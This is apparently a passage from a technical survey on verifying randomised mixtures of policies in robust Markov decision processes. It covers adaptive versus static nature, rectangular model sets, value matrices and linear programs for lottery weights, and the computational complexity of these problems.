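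Under a different score, no memoryless policy can do as well as the mixture. Suppose a run succeeds only if it reaches s₁ and takes the right action there, which is c in the first model and d in the second. The mixture succeeds with probability 0.45 in both models, while the best memoryless policy can guarantee a success probability of only 0.25. Finding the best memoryless policy is computationally hard in general.

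Grand-Clément explains why frequencies are of little use here. They have to satisfy a balance equation for every state s′:

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a),

where p₀ is the distribution of the starting state. The transition table P is part of the equation, so the frequencies change with the model even if the policy stays the same. When only the rewards are uncertain, P is common to all models, and one memoryless policy matches the mixture's expected return in every one of them. When the transitions are uncertain, a verifier should treat the memoryless version as a new policy and check it against the whole model set.

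### What a verifier must check in the implementation

The simplest correct implementation draws once, stores the result and uses it at every step. The stored result has to last for the whole run. If the robot restarts between its two steps and draws again, it fails with probability ½, so a 2% chance of such a restart raises the policy's failure rate from zero to 1%.

Storing the draw takes little memory, since a lottery over n policies needs only n possible values on top of whatever the policies themselves store. But this memory has to be reserved. Bovy and colleagues construct tasks in which an agent with limited memory must use all of it to remember an observation, leaving none for the draw, so it has to draw its actions at other steps independently.

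The step-by-step version needs more memory because it must track which components are still consistent with the history. Main and Randour give an example in which chance repeatedly moves the system into one of n side rooms or a final room. Each of the n components takes its own special action in its own side room and in the final room, and a default action everywhere else. If the system takes the default action in side room 3, it can't be running component 3. In the final room, the step-by-step policy must choose among the special actions of the remaining components. Because these components can form any non-empty subset, the policy needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states, while storing a single initial draw takes n.

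For 20 components, there are 1,048,575 memory states instead of 20. Storing which components remain takes only 20 bits, so the increase matters mainly for a verifier that has to examine every combination of memory state and world state.

If the components randomise, an exact step-by-step version of the mixture can be impossible with finite memory. In another of Main and Randour's examples, one component takes action a with probability ½ at every step, and the other never takes it. Drawing one of them at the start takes one bit of memory, to store the draw. If the policy instead randomises at every step, starting from equal weights, the first component's weight after k steps without a is 1/(2ᵏ + 1). This never reaches zero, so a always remains possible, yet the mixture has a 50% chance of never taking it. A policy with finitely many memory states and deterministic memory updates can't have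 both properties. If a is possible at every step, its probability has a smallest positive value, so the policy will almost surely take a sooner or later.

For a step-by-step implementation, the verifier must also confirm that the system records its own actions and uses them to update the weights, because fixed weights lead to the same failure as in the robot example. The verifier can check the updates against the log of states and actions, without any world model. Code that shifts the weights towards whichever world model seems more likely implements a different policy, which needs its own certificate.

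Finally, the system has to stick to the plan. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) considers a player who has a set of beliefs about an opponent and maximises her worst-case payoff. Kuhn's theorem still gives her equivalent strategies for every belief in the set, but she may want to change her plan halfway through.

In their example, the opponent plays L or R or opts out, and the player then chooses M or N without knowing whether the opponent played L or R. She gets −1 if the opponent opts out. Against R, M gives her 101 and N gives her 100, while against L, M gives her 0 and N gives her 101. Suppose she is sure that the opponent plays R with probability at least 95%, and knows nothing about the other 5%. Before the game, her worst case is that the opponent uses this 5% to opt out, so she plans to play M, which guarantees her an expected payoff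 of 95.90. If her turn comes, the opponent hasn't opted out, so the worst case for M is now L. To maximise her guarantee at that point, she plays M with probability 1/102. Planning this from the start would have guaranteed her only 94.96.

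## What nature knows and when it chooses

The joint bound assumes that nature picks one model, keeps it for the whole run and doesn't know which component the system has drawn. Real environments can violate these assumptions, because winds shift and competitors watch what a system does and adapt to it. A mixture can then lose most of its guarantee, and sometimes it falls below the component bound that a verifier calculated from fixed models.

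### Natures in order of power

Grand-Clément sorts adaptive natures by the moment at which they choose. With two weaker natures added at the top, the order is:

- A static nature picks one model from U before the run.
- A nature with a schedule picks a model for every step, but it writes the whole list before the run and can't react to anything.
- An adaptive nature that chooses before the state picks a model at each step, knowing all earlier states and actions but not the state the system is in now.
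- An adaptive nature that chooses after the state also knows the current state, but not the action the system is about to take.
- An adaptive nature that chooses after the action knows both.

Each nature can imitate all the weaker ones by ignoring some of what it knows, so a policy's worst-case value can only fall as we go down the list. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives its ordering of natures in the same way, from the fact that giving nature a larger class of strategies can only lower the minimum.

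A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much the timing can matter. A run starts in state s₀ or s₁ with equal probability. There are two final states, G and B, and the only reward is 1, for moving from s₀ to G. In model 1, action a₁ leads from s₀ to G, a₂ leads from s₀ to B, and s₁ always leads to B. In model 2, only a₂ leads from s₀ to G, and s₁ always leads to s₀, from which the run can still reach G one step later. The discount factor is ½.

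| Nature | Best guarantee that any policy can achieve |
|---|---|
| Static | 3/8 |
| Adaptive, chooses before the state | 5/16 |
| Adaptive, chooses after the state | 1/4 |
| Adaptive, chooses after the action | 0 |

Grand-Clément calculates the 5/16, and the other values follow from the same set-up. If nature is static, a move from s₁ to s₀ shows that model 2 is true, so the system takes a₂ and is certain to get the reward. If nature can switch models, that inference no longer holds, and the system can only choose its action at random with equal odds. If nature sees that the run starts in s₁, it uses model 1 there, which removes the system's second chance. If it also sees the action, it sends every attempt to B.

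A nature that chooses after seeing the state can use one model's transitions in one state and another model's in the next, so any links that U imposes between states do not constrain it. Grand-Clément proves that such a nature has exactly the same options under U as under the s-rectangular hull of U, the smallest set that contains U and lets transitions at different states vary independently. If nature also sees the action, the corresponding hull lets transitions vary independently across the actions within a state too. If U already has independence between states, seeing the state gives nature no new options, because it could have planned for every state beforehand. If U also has independence between actions, the same is true of seeing the action.

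### The inequality against a stronger nature

Write κ for a strategy of nature, meaning a rule that picks transition probabilities from whatever nature has seen, and K for the set of strategies open to it. As long as κ doesn't depend on the draw, the mixture's value against κ is Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, κ), because with probability wᵢ the run is simply a run of πᵢ against κ. The earlier proof then works with K in place of U:

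Σ wᵢ · min over κ in K of V(πᵢ, κ) ≤ min over κ in K of Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, κ).

(If no lowest value exists, "min" here means the greatest lower bound.) The inequality holds for every nature on the list. For an adaptive nature, call the left-hand side the adaptive component bound and the right-hand side the adaptive joint bound. Keeping one model throughout is also a strategy in K, so nature's minimum over K is at most its minimum over U. This gives

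adaptive component bound ≤ adaptive joint bound ≤ static joint bound.

The catch is on the left. A verifier who has checked the components only against fixed models has the static component bound, which can be higher than the adaptive joint bound. It is a safe floor against an adaptive nature if each component's worst case is the same against fixed and changing models. In that case the chain becomes

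component bound ≤ adaptive joint bound ≤ static joint bound.

Now suppose nature sees the draw. Its strategy is then a list κ₁, …, κₙ, with one model for each component that might be drawn, and the mixture's value is Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, κᵢ). Nature can minimise each term separately, as it can when each component faces its own model. The minimum is Σ wᵢ · min over κ in K of V(πᵢ, κ), so the inequality becomes an equality. This holds even if nature must keep to one model, provided it picks the model after seeing the draw.

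### The two buttons against a changing nature

In the running example with γ = 0.9, a single even draw between "always a₁" and "always a₂" guarantees about 2.37 against a fixed p. Let nature change p between visits to s₀, knowing all past actions but not the current one. (Only the transitions out of s₀ are uncertain, so it makes no difference whether nature chooses before or after seeing the state.)

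At the first visit, nature doesn't know which component was drawn, so the system reaches G with probability ½ whatever p nature picks. This is worth ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. The first press then reveals which component was drawn. From then on, nature sets p to 0 if the system pressed a₁ and to 1 if it pressed a₂, so the system never reaches G again and the whole run is worth 0.45.

If nature sees the current action or the draw, it can make even the first press fail. The value is then 0, which equals the component bound.

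The table adds two policies from earlier sections. One tosses a fair coin at every visit to s₀. The other is the even mixture of the two learning policies, which start with different buttons and switch permanently if the first press fails.

| Nature | Even draw between the two buttons | Fresh coin at every visit | Even draw between the two learning policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one p | 2.37 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
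| Changes p on a schedule | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Changes p, sees past actions only | 0.45 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Changes p, sees the current action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps one p, but picks it after seeing the draw | 0 | – | 3.84 |

Flipping a fresh coin for each action keeps its full value against a nature that sees only past actions, because those actions don't help nature predict the next one. Grand-Clément shows that no policy can do better against this nature. A designer who chose the single draw because it is easier to explain would get a weaker guarantee here.

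Drawing a policy only once still works if nature must fix p for every visit in advance, because the system still presses the right button with probability ½ each time. Changes in p harm this mixture only when nature can choose them after observing the system.

The learning policies have the opposite weakness. They fail on nearly every visit under a schedule that sets p to 1 for the first visit and to 0 for all later ones. The policy that tried a₁ first succeeds and keeps to a₁, while the one that tried a₂ first fails and switches to a₁. Both then press the wrong button for the rest of the run. Nature can set this schedule without observing either policy's actions, because both policies settle on a₁ after the first visit.

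The longer the run, the more the system loses when nature can see its past actions. In general, the single draw guarantees ½γ/(1 − γ²) against a fixed p and ½γ against a nature that sees past actions, so the second guarantee is 1 − γ² times the first. The system keeps 19% of its guarantee at γ = 0.9 and about 2% at γ = 0.99, where the guarantee falls from 24.87 to 0.495.

### How nature infers the draw

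In the running example a single action reveals the component. Usually nature has to work it out gradually, by Bayes' rule. Suppose nature believes, with probability bᵢ, that the system is running component i, and it then sees the system take action a in state s. If the components are stationary, the new belief is

bᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σⱼ bⱼ πⱼ(a | s).

The belief starts at the lottery's weights. After a history h, the belief in component i equals wᵢ(h), the weight that the step-by-step form of the mixture gives to that component. Nature's choices of transition probabilities cancel out here too, because they don't depend on the draw. Anyone who knows the components and can see the states and actions can calculate this belief.

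Nature's task is therefore a decision problem under partial observation. It sees the state of the world but not the component, and it has to act on its belief. If nature chooses after the state and U lets different states vary independently, the lowest expected return it can force from state s with belief b satisfies

W(s, b) = min over P_s of Σᵢ bᵢ Σ_a πᵢ(a | s) Σ_s′ P_s(a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ W(s′, bᵃ) ],

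where P_s ranges over the transition probabilities that U allows in state s, and bᵃ is the belief after seeing action a. The adaptive joint bound is W at the starting state with b equal to the lottery's weights. Grand-Clément gives an equation of the same type for a nature that doesn't yet know the current state, with a belief about states instead of components.

The inequality also follows from the concavity of W. For any fixed strategy of nature, the mixture's value is linear in b. W is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in b. When b puts all its weight on component i, W equals that component's own worst case. Because W is concave, its value at any b is at least the weighted average of the components' worst cases, with weights given by b.

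Components that randomise are harder to tell apart. Suppose one component presses a₁ with probability 0.8 at every visit to s₀, the other does so with probability 0.2, and the system picks one by a fair coin toss. If nature assigns probability b to the first component, it expects a₁ with probability 0.2 + 0.6b and makes the more likely button the wrong one. The system then succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6 · min(b, 1 − b). At the first visit b is 0.5, so the chance of success is 0.5. One press moves b to 0.8 or 0.2, which lowers the chance of success to 0.32 at the second visit, and on average it then drifts towards 0.2.

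Adding up the discounted rewards gives an adaptive joint bound of about 1.46, which lies between the component bound of 0.95 and the static joint bound of 2.37. Because the components randomise, nature cannot tell at first which one was drawn, and the mixture guarantees about three times the 0.45 guaranteed by the draw between two fixed buttons.

Nature still learns less from seeing every action than from seeing the draw. Suppose both components begin by taking the same road, and nature then decides whether it leads to bridge A or bridge B. One component can cross only A safely and the other only B. Each has a worst-case safety probability of 0, but their even mixture is safe with probability ½ against a nature that sees every earlier action, because the components have behaved identically up to that point. The gap between the mixture's worst case and its components' persists to the extent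 that the components act alike before nature makes the choices that matter.

### When a changing nature is no worse than a fixed one

Iyengar proved in 2005 that the worst case is often the same whether nature fixes the transition probabilities once or can change them at every step. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) states that this holds when the system uses a stationary policy and the model set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each pair of state and action vary independently of those for other pairs.

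When the policy is stationary, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own, as Li and Shapiro (2023) show in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Nature's "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its aim is the lowest return. With discounting and no time limit, such a process has a stationary, deterministic solution, so one of nature's best replies uses the same probabilities whenever the system returns to a given state. Those probabilities form a single table. If U is rectangular, the table belongs to U, so a static nature could have picked it at the start.

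Grand-Clément extends the result to s-rectangular sets, in which different states vary independently but the actions within a state may be linked. For these sets, nature must choose without seeing the current action. The fresh coin in the running example shows why, since its value stays at 2.37 when p changes but falls to 0 if nature can see each press.

Li and Shapiro also show that full independence isn't necessary for the best achievable guarantee to be the same against a fixed and an adaptive nature. It is enough that, at each step, a single table is the worst in every state, whatever the system does there. One way to ensure this is (s,a)-rectangularity.

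Without rectangularity, the result can fail completely. Grand-Clément's example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and only one action. The run starts in s₀, and the system earns 1 at each step where the state does not change. One table sends both states to s₀, another sends both to s₁, and U contains these two tables and every blend of them. In a blend with parameter λ, the next state is s₀ with probability λ from either state.

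If nature keeps one λ, the first step pays λ on average. At every later step, the system is in s₀ with probability λ and stays there with probability λ, or is in s₁ with probability 1 − λ and stays there with probability 1 − λ. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is

λ + 9 · (λ² + (1 − λ)²).

The lowest value is about 4.99, at λ = 17/36. But if nature can change tables, it sends the system to s₁, then s₀, then s₁ again, and so on, so the state changes at every step and the return is 0.

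The worst case is λ = 0 in s₀ and λ = 1 in s₁. Each table in U uses the same λ for both states, so no single table has this combination, but nature can get the same effect by switching tables. A schedule fixed in advance is enough, so nature doesn't need to observe the run. There is only one action, so every component behaves identically. A verifier who considered only fixed models would certify 4.99 for each component and for any mixture, but those certificates would guarantee nothing if the world alternated between tables.

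A finite list of rival models is usually not rectangular. Zouitine and colleagues warn that even a list of tables taken from a rectangular set need not be rectangular, so Iyengar's result may not apply to it.

Rectangularity isn't sufficient if the components have memory. The two learning policies have a static component bound of 3.84, but their even mixture is worth only 0.45 when p can change. This happens even though the model set is s-rectangular, because the policies aren't stationary.

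If a mixture's components are stationary and the set is suitably rectangular, Iyengar's result lets a verifier check each component against fixed models and average the results. That average is the component bound, and it also holds against an adaptive nature. The result doesn't extend to the joint bound, because the mixture's actions depend on which component was drawn, so the mixture isn't stationary. In the running example, letting nature adapt leaves the component bound at 0 but lowers the joint bound from 2.37 to 0.45.

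Grand-Clément proves that, against an adaptive nature that sees the current state, some stationary policy does at least as well as any policy with memory, including every mixture. That stationary policy may have to randomise at each step. If nature also sees the current action, its options form an (s,a)-rectangular set, and the system doesn't need to randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists stationary deterministic policies as sufficient for such sets. A designer who only wants the highest worst-case guarantee against such a nature therefore doesn't need a lottery, though one may still be a good compromise between people who want different policies.

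### Stickiness and order of play

The same issues arise when the system can't see the state of the world and has to rely on observations. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses "stickiness" for how firmly nature's choices stay in place. With full stickiness, nature fixes every uncertain probability at the start, and with zero stickiness it may choose again at every step.

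They illustrate this with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so full stickiness fits. Wind changes over time, which calls for zero stickiness. In an intermediate case, a town may try out several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one, after which the drone's chance of detection stays the same.

Bovy and colleagues construct a partially observed model with an (s,a)-rectangular set in which the best guarantee is 66⅔ with full stickiness and 65½ with zero stickiness. This small difference shows that Iyengar's equivalence doesn't carry over to partially observed models. When a system can't see the state, it generally needs to remember past observations, and nature can then gain by adapting its choices to what has happened so far. A mixture gives nature the same opportunity even when the system can see the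 state, because the stored draw is also a kind of memory.

Order of play determines whether nature chooses before or after it sees the system's current action. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, the best guarantee is 150 if nature moves first and 30 if the system moves first.

Suilen and colleagues give a one-step example. Action a yields a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and action b swaps these probabilities. Nature can pick any x from 0.1 to 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing x, it makes the lower reward 90% likely, and the system gets 55 on average. If nature has to choose first, a system that tosses a fair coin between a and b gets 75 on average, whatever x is. Each action has a worst case of 55, so the component bound is 55, and the gap of 20 exists only because nature can't see how the coin lands.

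### Which nature fits which world

Slides from PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, describe the choice between fixed and changing uncertainty as a modelling decision, for example about the timing of events. Bovy and colleagues point out that existing algorithms for partially observed models make different implicit assumptions about this choice. A certificate that specifies the model set and the policy, but not what nature knows and when it chooses, is therefore incomplete. In the four-state example above, it could refer to any guarantee from 3/8 down to 0.

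A static nature suits a world that is unknown but doesn't change during the run, such as an aircraft whose exact mass and shape the designers don't know. The static joint bound applies in full. The operators can even announce which policy was drawn, because the announcement doesn't change the aircraft's mass or shape.

If the world drifts independently of the system, a schedule is the natural model. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shop where the distribution of customer demand changes from day to day. In the paper's version, nature also sees the current state. This can matter for a mixture, because today's stock level reflects past orders and may hint at which component placed them. Under drift, the main question is whether each component's certificate allows for change. Certificates for stationary components checked over a rectangular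 set do, but those for components that learn, or those based on a short list of complete models, may not.

An adaptive nature is appropriate when other agents watch the system and respond. The same paper describes software that learned to bid in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and then has to work in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Competitors can study the software's past bids and adjust theirs. If the software drew one of two bidding policies at the start of the year, competitors could probably identify which one within days, and most of the benefit of drawing at random would be lost. Drawing again at each auction would hide the next bid better, but that creates a new policy, which needs its own certificate.

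Which adaptive nature to use depends on how much such agents can see before they respond. In the shop example, customers don't know how much stock the manager has just ordered, so demand can depend on the stock level but not on today's order. Letting nature react to the order would be too pessimistic. At a road junction, by contrast, the paper argues that turning left and turning right lead to such different surroundings that the uncertainty after each action can reasonably vary independently.

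An adaptive nature may be needed even when no one in the world observes the policy. If a model leaves out a variable that past actions affect, later outcomes will appear to depend on those actions. For example, customers who bought a lot during last month's sale may buy less this month because their cupboards are full. If the shop's model tracks only its own stock, this drop in demand can look much like the response of an opponent who has noticed which pricing policy the shop drew.

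The most demanding case is an opponent who can read the system's memory. If the system stores its draw, the opponent learns immediately which policy was drawn, and only the component bound still holds. The step-by-step form of the mixture is safer because it stores only weights, which an observer could calculate anyway. In the running example, it still guarantees 0.45 against an opponent who reads the memory before the first press, whereas the stored draw guarantees 0.

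## Computing and certifying the joint bound

To find a policy's worst-case value over a finite list of models, a verifier has to compute the policy's value in each one. A certificate that reports only the lowest value omits the others, but the worst case of a mixture depends on them.

In the dam example, the operators draw lots between keeping the reservoir low and keeping it full. Suppose there are only two rainfall models, and a policy's value is the probability of a season with neither a flood nor a water shortage.

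| | Wet model | Dry model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reservoir | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full reservoir | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A lottery that picks the low reservoir with probability 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.952 in the wet model and 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.896 in the dry model. Its joint bound is the lower score, 0.896. Someone who saw only the last column could claim no more than the component bound, 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.88.

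The two middle columns form the *value matrix*, with a row for each policy, a column for each model, and entries Vᵢⱼ = V(πᵢ, Mⱼ). The joint bound is

min over j of Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢⱼ,

which takes one multiplication of the weights by the matrix and then a minimum. For ten policies and 50 models, the certificates have to record 500 numbers. If the parties later change the weights, they only have to redo the arithmetic, not the verification.

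The matrix entries needn't be exact. If each one is a sound lower bound on the true value, the result is a sound lower bound on the mixture's worst case. But the models' rewards must be on the same scale, or the minimum may pick out a model because of its units. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* warns that experts who write different models because they disagree, for instance about how to protect an endangered bird, need to calibrate their rewards in this way. The calculation also assumes a static nature, meaning that the world doesn't switch between models during a run, since the matrix has no column for one that does.

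### The best weights and the least favourable prior

If the weights are open to choice, linear programming finds the best ones. It is a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and here the problem is to

maximise v
subject to Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢⱼ ≥ v for every model j, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The dam problem is small enough to solve by hand. With weight w on the low reservoir, the lottery scores 0.91 + 0.07w in the wet model and 0.95 − 0.09w in the dry one. The first score rises with w and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at w = 0.25. Both scores are then 0.9275.

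For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the same steps give

w = (d − c) / (a − b + d − c) and v = (ad − bc) / (a − b + d − c),

provided that a and d are each larger than both b and c.

The 60:40 lottery guarantees 0.896, less than the 0.91 guaranteed by keeping the reservoir full. The parties may still prefer the lottery as a compromise, but they can see from the matrix that it lowers the guarantee by 0.014.

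Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is nature's problem of choosing a probability qⱼ for each model so that even the best policy does badly on average:

minimise u
subject to Σⱼ qⱼ Vᵢⱼ ≤ u for every policy i, Σⱼ qⱼ = 1 and every qⱼ ≥ 0.

Statisticians call the solution the *least favourable prior*. For the dam, it gives the wet model a probability of 0.5625, and both policies then average 0.9275. Nobody has to believe this prior for it to be useful. A lottery's worst case is never above its average under a prior, and under this one no policy averages more than 0.9275, so no lottery between the two policies can guarantee more. A certificate that includes both the weights and the prior lets anyone check, with a few multiplications, that the guarantee holds and that no other weights would improve it. (If the entries are only lower bounds,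 the first check still works but the second doesn't.)

The prior is also useful for screening new candidates. Suppose a new policy keeps the reservoir half full and scores 0.93 in the wet model and 0.92 in the dry one. Its worst case is better than that of either original policy, but its average under the prior is about 0.926. Because this is below the best guarantee of 0.9275, adding the policy to the lottery can't improve that guarantee.

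### Why n models need at most n policies

Brice and colleagues prove that, for a task with a fixed number of steps and n possible models, some optimal mixture uses at most n deterministic policies, even when the designer isn't limited to a short list.

The proof is geometric. By Kuhn's theorem, every policy for such a task is equivalent to a lottery over the task's finitely many deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy can be represented by a point whose n coordinates are its values in the n models. A lottery's point is the average of its deterministic policies' points, weighted by their probabilities, so the points of all the lotteries form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points.

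Carathéodory's theorem states that any point of a convex hull in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the original points. This leaves one policy too many. The n + 1 points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when n = 2. The point of the simplex with the highest minimum coordinate can't lie strictly inside it, because from an interior point one could raise all n values slightly at the same time. It must lie on a face, and a face has only n corners. (If the simplex is flat, Carathéodory's theorem already gives n points.)

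No smaller number works in general. In the urn game, the player tries not to name the colour of the ball. Suppose there are ten models, each with an urn of a different single colour. Choosing at random among all ten colours guarantees $0.80 on average, but a player who uses only nine can guarantee at most $7/9, or about $0.78.

The theorem limits how many policies the best guarantee requires. People who randomize for other reasons, such as giving each of five parties a chance, may reasonably want to mix more policies than there are models.

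### Searching over all policies

The theorem doesn't specify which n policies to use, and the full value matrix would be far too large to write down. In one robot-navigation task, the robot has four actions and 28 possible observations. A deterministic two-step plan assigns an action to each first observation and each pair of observations, so there are more than 10⁴⁸⁰ such plans.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* avoids the full matrix by making the model's identity a hidden part of the starting state. Nature's choice of a model then becomes a choice of starting state, so methods for planning with a hidden state apply. The algorithm represents each plan by its value from each possible starting state, builds longer plans from shorter ones, and uses linear programming to find the worst starting distribution. A faster approximate version keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value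 and explores where the two are furthest apart.

Brice and colleagues build plans backwards too, but they record only one value per model:

1. When no steps remain, the vector for a situation lists the expected reward in each model.
2. When ℓ steps remain, the algorithm tries every action. For each observation that could follow, it picks one of the vectors already computed for ℓ − 1 steps, and it combines these picks using each model's own probabilities. An observation that is impossible in some model rules that model out.
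3. It deletes a vector if another is at least as high in every model.
4. At the end, it looks for the best lottery over the vectors that remain.

The deletions are safe because replacing a dominated sub-plan with the better one never lowers the value in any model. Without them, the program soon ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory.

In one of the three benchmarks, a robot collects rocks from a grid. It knows where the rocks are but not which ones are good, so each possible set of good rocks is a model. The other two are navigating indoors from an unknown starting position and identifying an approaching aircraft as friend or foe. The table gives selected running times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

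| Task | Models | Steps | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 2 | 2 | 304 | 0.02 |
| Navigation, same map | 2 | 6 | over 3,600 | 914 |
| Aircraft identification | 3 | 3 | 214 | 0.61 |
| Rocks, 3 × 3 grid, four of seven good | 35 | 5 | over 3,600 | 784 |
| Rocks, 5 × 5 grid, one of two good | 2 | 7 | 25 | 164 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid, one of two good | 2 | 7 | 53 | 176 |

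The new method was faster in almost every case. The paper reports an average speedup of 14,537 times on the tasks both programs finished, but much of that average comes from very short tasks that the new program solves in milliseconds. The older method was faster in the last two rows. On the 5 × 5 grid, each extra step multiplies the new method's time by roughly nine but adds only three to five seconds to the older method's, so the older method is faster by the seventh step.

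Allowing an approximate answer sometimes helped the older tool. With a permitted error of 10, it took 215 seconds to solve a 3 × 3 rock task that it had failed to finish in an hour. But a good rock is worth 10, so the answer could be off by the value of a whole good rock.

Neither program solved a task longer than seven steps. For now, exact search over all policies is practical only for short tasks, but the matrix calculation for already verified policies has no such limit.

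### How hard the search is in theory

Brice and colleagues also prove that finding the best guarantee for a partially observed task with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the time may grow exponentially, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable within that memory limit. Their proof relies on the n-policies result. An algorithm can guess n plans one action at a time, erase each part of a plan after evaluating it, and keep only the vectors of values.

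The same task is already PSPACE-complete with a single known model, so a list of models doesn't move it into a harder complexity class. Bovy and colleagues show that whether a list of models has this effect depends on the type of task.

| Task with a fixed number of steps | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| The system sees the full state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| The system sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
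| The system sees nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| It sees part of the state, and nothing is random | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| It sees part of the state but may use only the latest observation and the time | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. The first row matters most for models like the one in the running example. Planning is easy when the system sees the state and knows the model, but it becomes PSPACE-complete when the model could be any of several and the system has to learn about it from the history.

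Bovy and colleagues explain the NP-complete rows by a property they call closure under hidden mixtures. Drawing one of several blind tasks at random gives another blind task, whose best plan is still a sequence of actions. By the minimax theorem, the best guarantee equals the best average under the least favourable prior, so an optimal lottery can consist of n such sequences. An algorithm can guess the sequences and check them with a linear program.

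A lottery isn't needed in one special case, where the models differ only in the chance that the system sees the state, and each model's chance is the same in every state. Seeing the state more often never hurts, so the least favourable prior puts all its weight on the model with the lowest chance. A policy that is optimal for that model also achieves the best guarantee.

The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Polynomials appear when a policy can't remember an initial draw and has to randomise separately at each step, because the probabilities at different steps multiply. Even tiny problems can have irrational solutions. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards in which the best policy must take one action with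 probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732. In contrast, if the value matrix contains only rational numbers, there is always an optimal lottery with rational weights.

Memory can therefore make planning computationally easier. For blind tasks, Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if the system has at least as many memory states as there are models, which is enough to record which of n plans was drawn. If the permitted ratio of memory states to models is fixed at any value below one, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

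### Infinite model sets

A value matrix isn't available when U contains infinitely many models, for example every table within some margin of an estimate. Grand-Clément presents a proof that even finding the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard for general convex sets of tables.

The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given n towns joined by one-way roads, whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and there is only one action, so only one policy is possible. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities into each town. The system starts in a home town and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there.

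Nature minimizes the return by keeping the system away from home for as long as possible. The second constraint limits the average time until the next visit home to at most n steps, so the expected return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach this minimum only if the system comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through all the towns. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is about 1.535 if such a trip exists and higher if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always compute the worst case quickly would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

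The constraint on roads into a town links the probabilities at different states, so this set isn't rectangular. Rectangular sets are usually much easier, but Grand-Clément also proves NP-hardness for an s-rectangular set in which rewards and transitions are uncertain together and the reward depends on the next state. (He credits ChatGPT with finding this proof.) There, the lowest return is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest set of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Computing ω is another standard NP-hard problem.

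### One world for several policies

When the set is rectangular, the rewards are known and the policy is stationary, robust dynamic programming finds the worst table efficiently by treating each state separately. This works because the worst transition probabilities out of a state depend only on how valuable each next state is for that policy. It doesn't work for a mixture, because a next state may be good for one component and bad for another, and the same transition probabilities apply to both. Which component matters more at a given state depends on how often each one reaches it, which depends on the transition probabilities at other states.

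Finding the joint bound is NP-hard even for an (s,a)-rectangular set and stationary deterministic components. To see why, suppose a world contains n switches. A component that inspects switch j finds it on with probability pⱼ and off otherwise, and nature can set each pⱼ independently to any value from 0 to 1. Each component inspects three different switches and has a listed position for each, such as "2 on, 5 off, 9 on". It fails if any of the three is in its listed position and succeeds otherwise.

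Nature can make any one component fail by setting a single switch, so every component's worst-case value is 0, and the component bound is also 0. If all the weights are positive, the joint bound is 0 only when one setting of the switches makes every component fail. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the NP-complete problem 3SAT, with the switches as variables and the components as clauses. Intermediate probabilities don't let nature do any better, because a component is certain to fail only if at least one of its switches is certain to be in the listed position.

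This construction needs one component for every clause, so it doesn't show that a lottery between two or three policies is hard to evaluate. Grand-Clément reports that finding the policy with the best average return over just two models is NP-hard. Nature's problem is similar, with the components as the models and the transition table as the policy. But that result concerns policies that can react to the history, whereas a static nature must commit to one table, so it doesn't settle the question either.

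### Splitting the model set into cells

A verifier can still obtain a sound guarantee between the component bound and the joint bound, and tighten it for as long as time allows. The method needs only lower bounds for one component at a time:

1. Divide U into cells that together cover it.
2. In each cell, find every component's lowest value.
3. Average these values with the lottery's weights.
4. Take the lowest average over all the cells.

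For cells C₁, …, C_K, the result is

R = min over k of Σᵢ wᵢ · min over M in C_k of V(πᵢ, M).

It is as if nature could pick a different model for each component, but only from within one cell.

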